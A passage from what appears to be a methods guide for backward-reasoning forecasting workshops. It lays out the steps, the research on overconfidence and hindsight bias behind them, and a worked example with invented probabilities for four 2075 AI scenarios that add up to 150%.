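| Agree on a date and on end states that exclude one another, including some that participants suggest | Partly tested |
| After a shared briefing, privately record a probability for each end state, with reasons | Partly tested |
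| Assign groups at random to different end states | Inferred |
| Work back from the end state and name an exit at each step | Inferred |
| Explain one other end state that seems plausible | Tested |
| Estimate probabilities in a separate session from the search for paths | Inferred |
| Divide 100% among all the end states and "something else" | Tested only within a wider training course |

The first step draws on a 1994 study by Koehler, which Hirt and Markman mention. People who had to come up with their own hypotheses before predicting considered more alternatives and were less overconfident than people who only judged hypotheses they were given. The group also has to settle definitions at this step, such as whether a dictatorship supported by AI counts as human disempowerment. Otherwise, two groups may claim the same future.

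Recording estimates first may make participants' views less likely to shift, as forming an early impression did in the 1983 football study. It can also stop them from misremembering where they started. Roese and Vohs note that people recall an earlier judgement better, and show less hindsight bias, if they processed it more deeply at the time, so it is worth asking for reasons as well as numbers. Estimates should stay private, and the organiser shouldn't mention a figure, because it could act as an anchor.

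Random assignment doesn't reduce anyone's bias, but it can reveal the bias, as it did in the transport workshops. It also ensures that someone in the group has thought hard about each of the other futures.

Exits might help because they are small counterexplanations, but researchers have tested counterexplanation only on whole outcomes. One exit per step is probably enough. Three at each of four steps would make twelve, about the number that people in Sanna's studies found difficult. The wording may matter too. "What could have prevented this?" invites answers like "voters should have acted sooner", which help explain the disaster, just as the tennis player's lack of training explained her defeat. "What else could happen from here?" keeps attention on other futures.

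Groups shouldn't estimate a path's probability right after finding it. They can search for paths in the morning, hear the other groups' paths and exits in the middle of the day, and make their estimates in the afternoon. Asking outsiders to estimate the probability of a group's path would not be a neutral test, because reading someone else's explanation can also raise confidence. This procedure takes most of a day, while a premortem can take an hour. A group that only wants a list of weaknesses to fix can skip the estimates.

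### Four groups and a total of 150%

Suppose four groups each work back from a different situation in 2075. Each group gives the average probability of its own end state before anyone has to make the numbers add up. The figures are invented.

| End state | The group's own estimate | Scaled to a total of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Human disempowerment | 40% | 27% |
| A small group of people rules with the help of AI | 35% | 23% |
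| AI does most work and most people keep their influence | 45% | 30% |
| Governments restrict AI and most people keep their influence | 30% | 20% |
| Total | 150% | 100% |

At most one of these can be true in 2075, so the four estimates are at least 50 points too high in total, or 12.5 points each on average. At least two groups must have overestimated, because any three of the estimates add up to at least 105%.

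The total doesn't show which groups gave wrong estimates. The 40% for disempowerment could be too low, or it could be exactly right if the other groups should have said 25%, 20% and 15%.

The total also does not show that working backward caused the excess, since estimates can add up to too much before anyone has explained anything, and small groups can differ by chance. Estimates recorded before the exercise help separate these causes. If the four groups' estimates for their own end states rose from a total of 110% to 150%, the average increase was 10 points. If a comparison group with the same briefing, but no assumed end state, went from 110% to 114% on the same four questions, its average increase was 1 point, so the exercise probably accounts for about 9 of the 10 points.

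Another check is to have every participant estimate the probability of each of the four end states. If the group assigned disempowerment gives it 40% and the other three groups give it 28% on average, the 12-point gap comes from either the assignment or chance. This check works even if each participant's probabilities add up to 100%, in which case the total can't be used to detect an effect.

The scaled figure of 27% isn't a forecast, because it assumes that every group exaggerated by the same proportion and that no other outcome is possible. Reserving 10% for "something else" would lower it to 24%. If the disempowerment group's original estimate was correct, scaling made it wrong. Organisers who publish a single number should print the estimates from before the exercise beside it.
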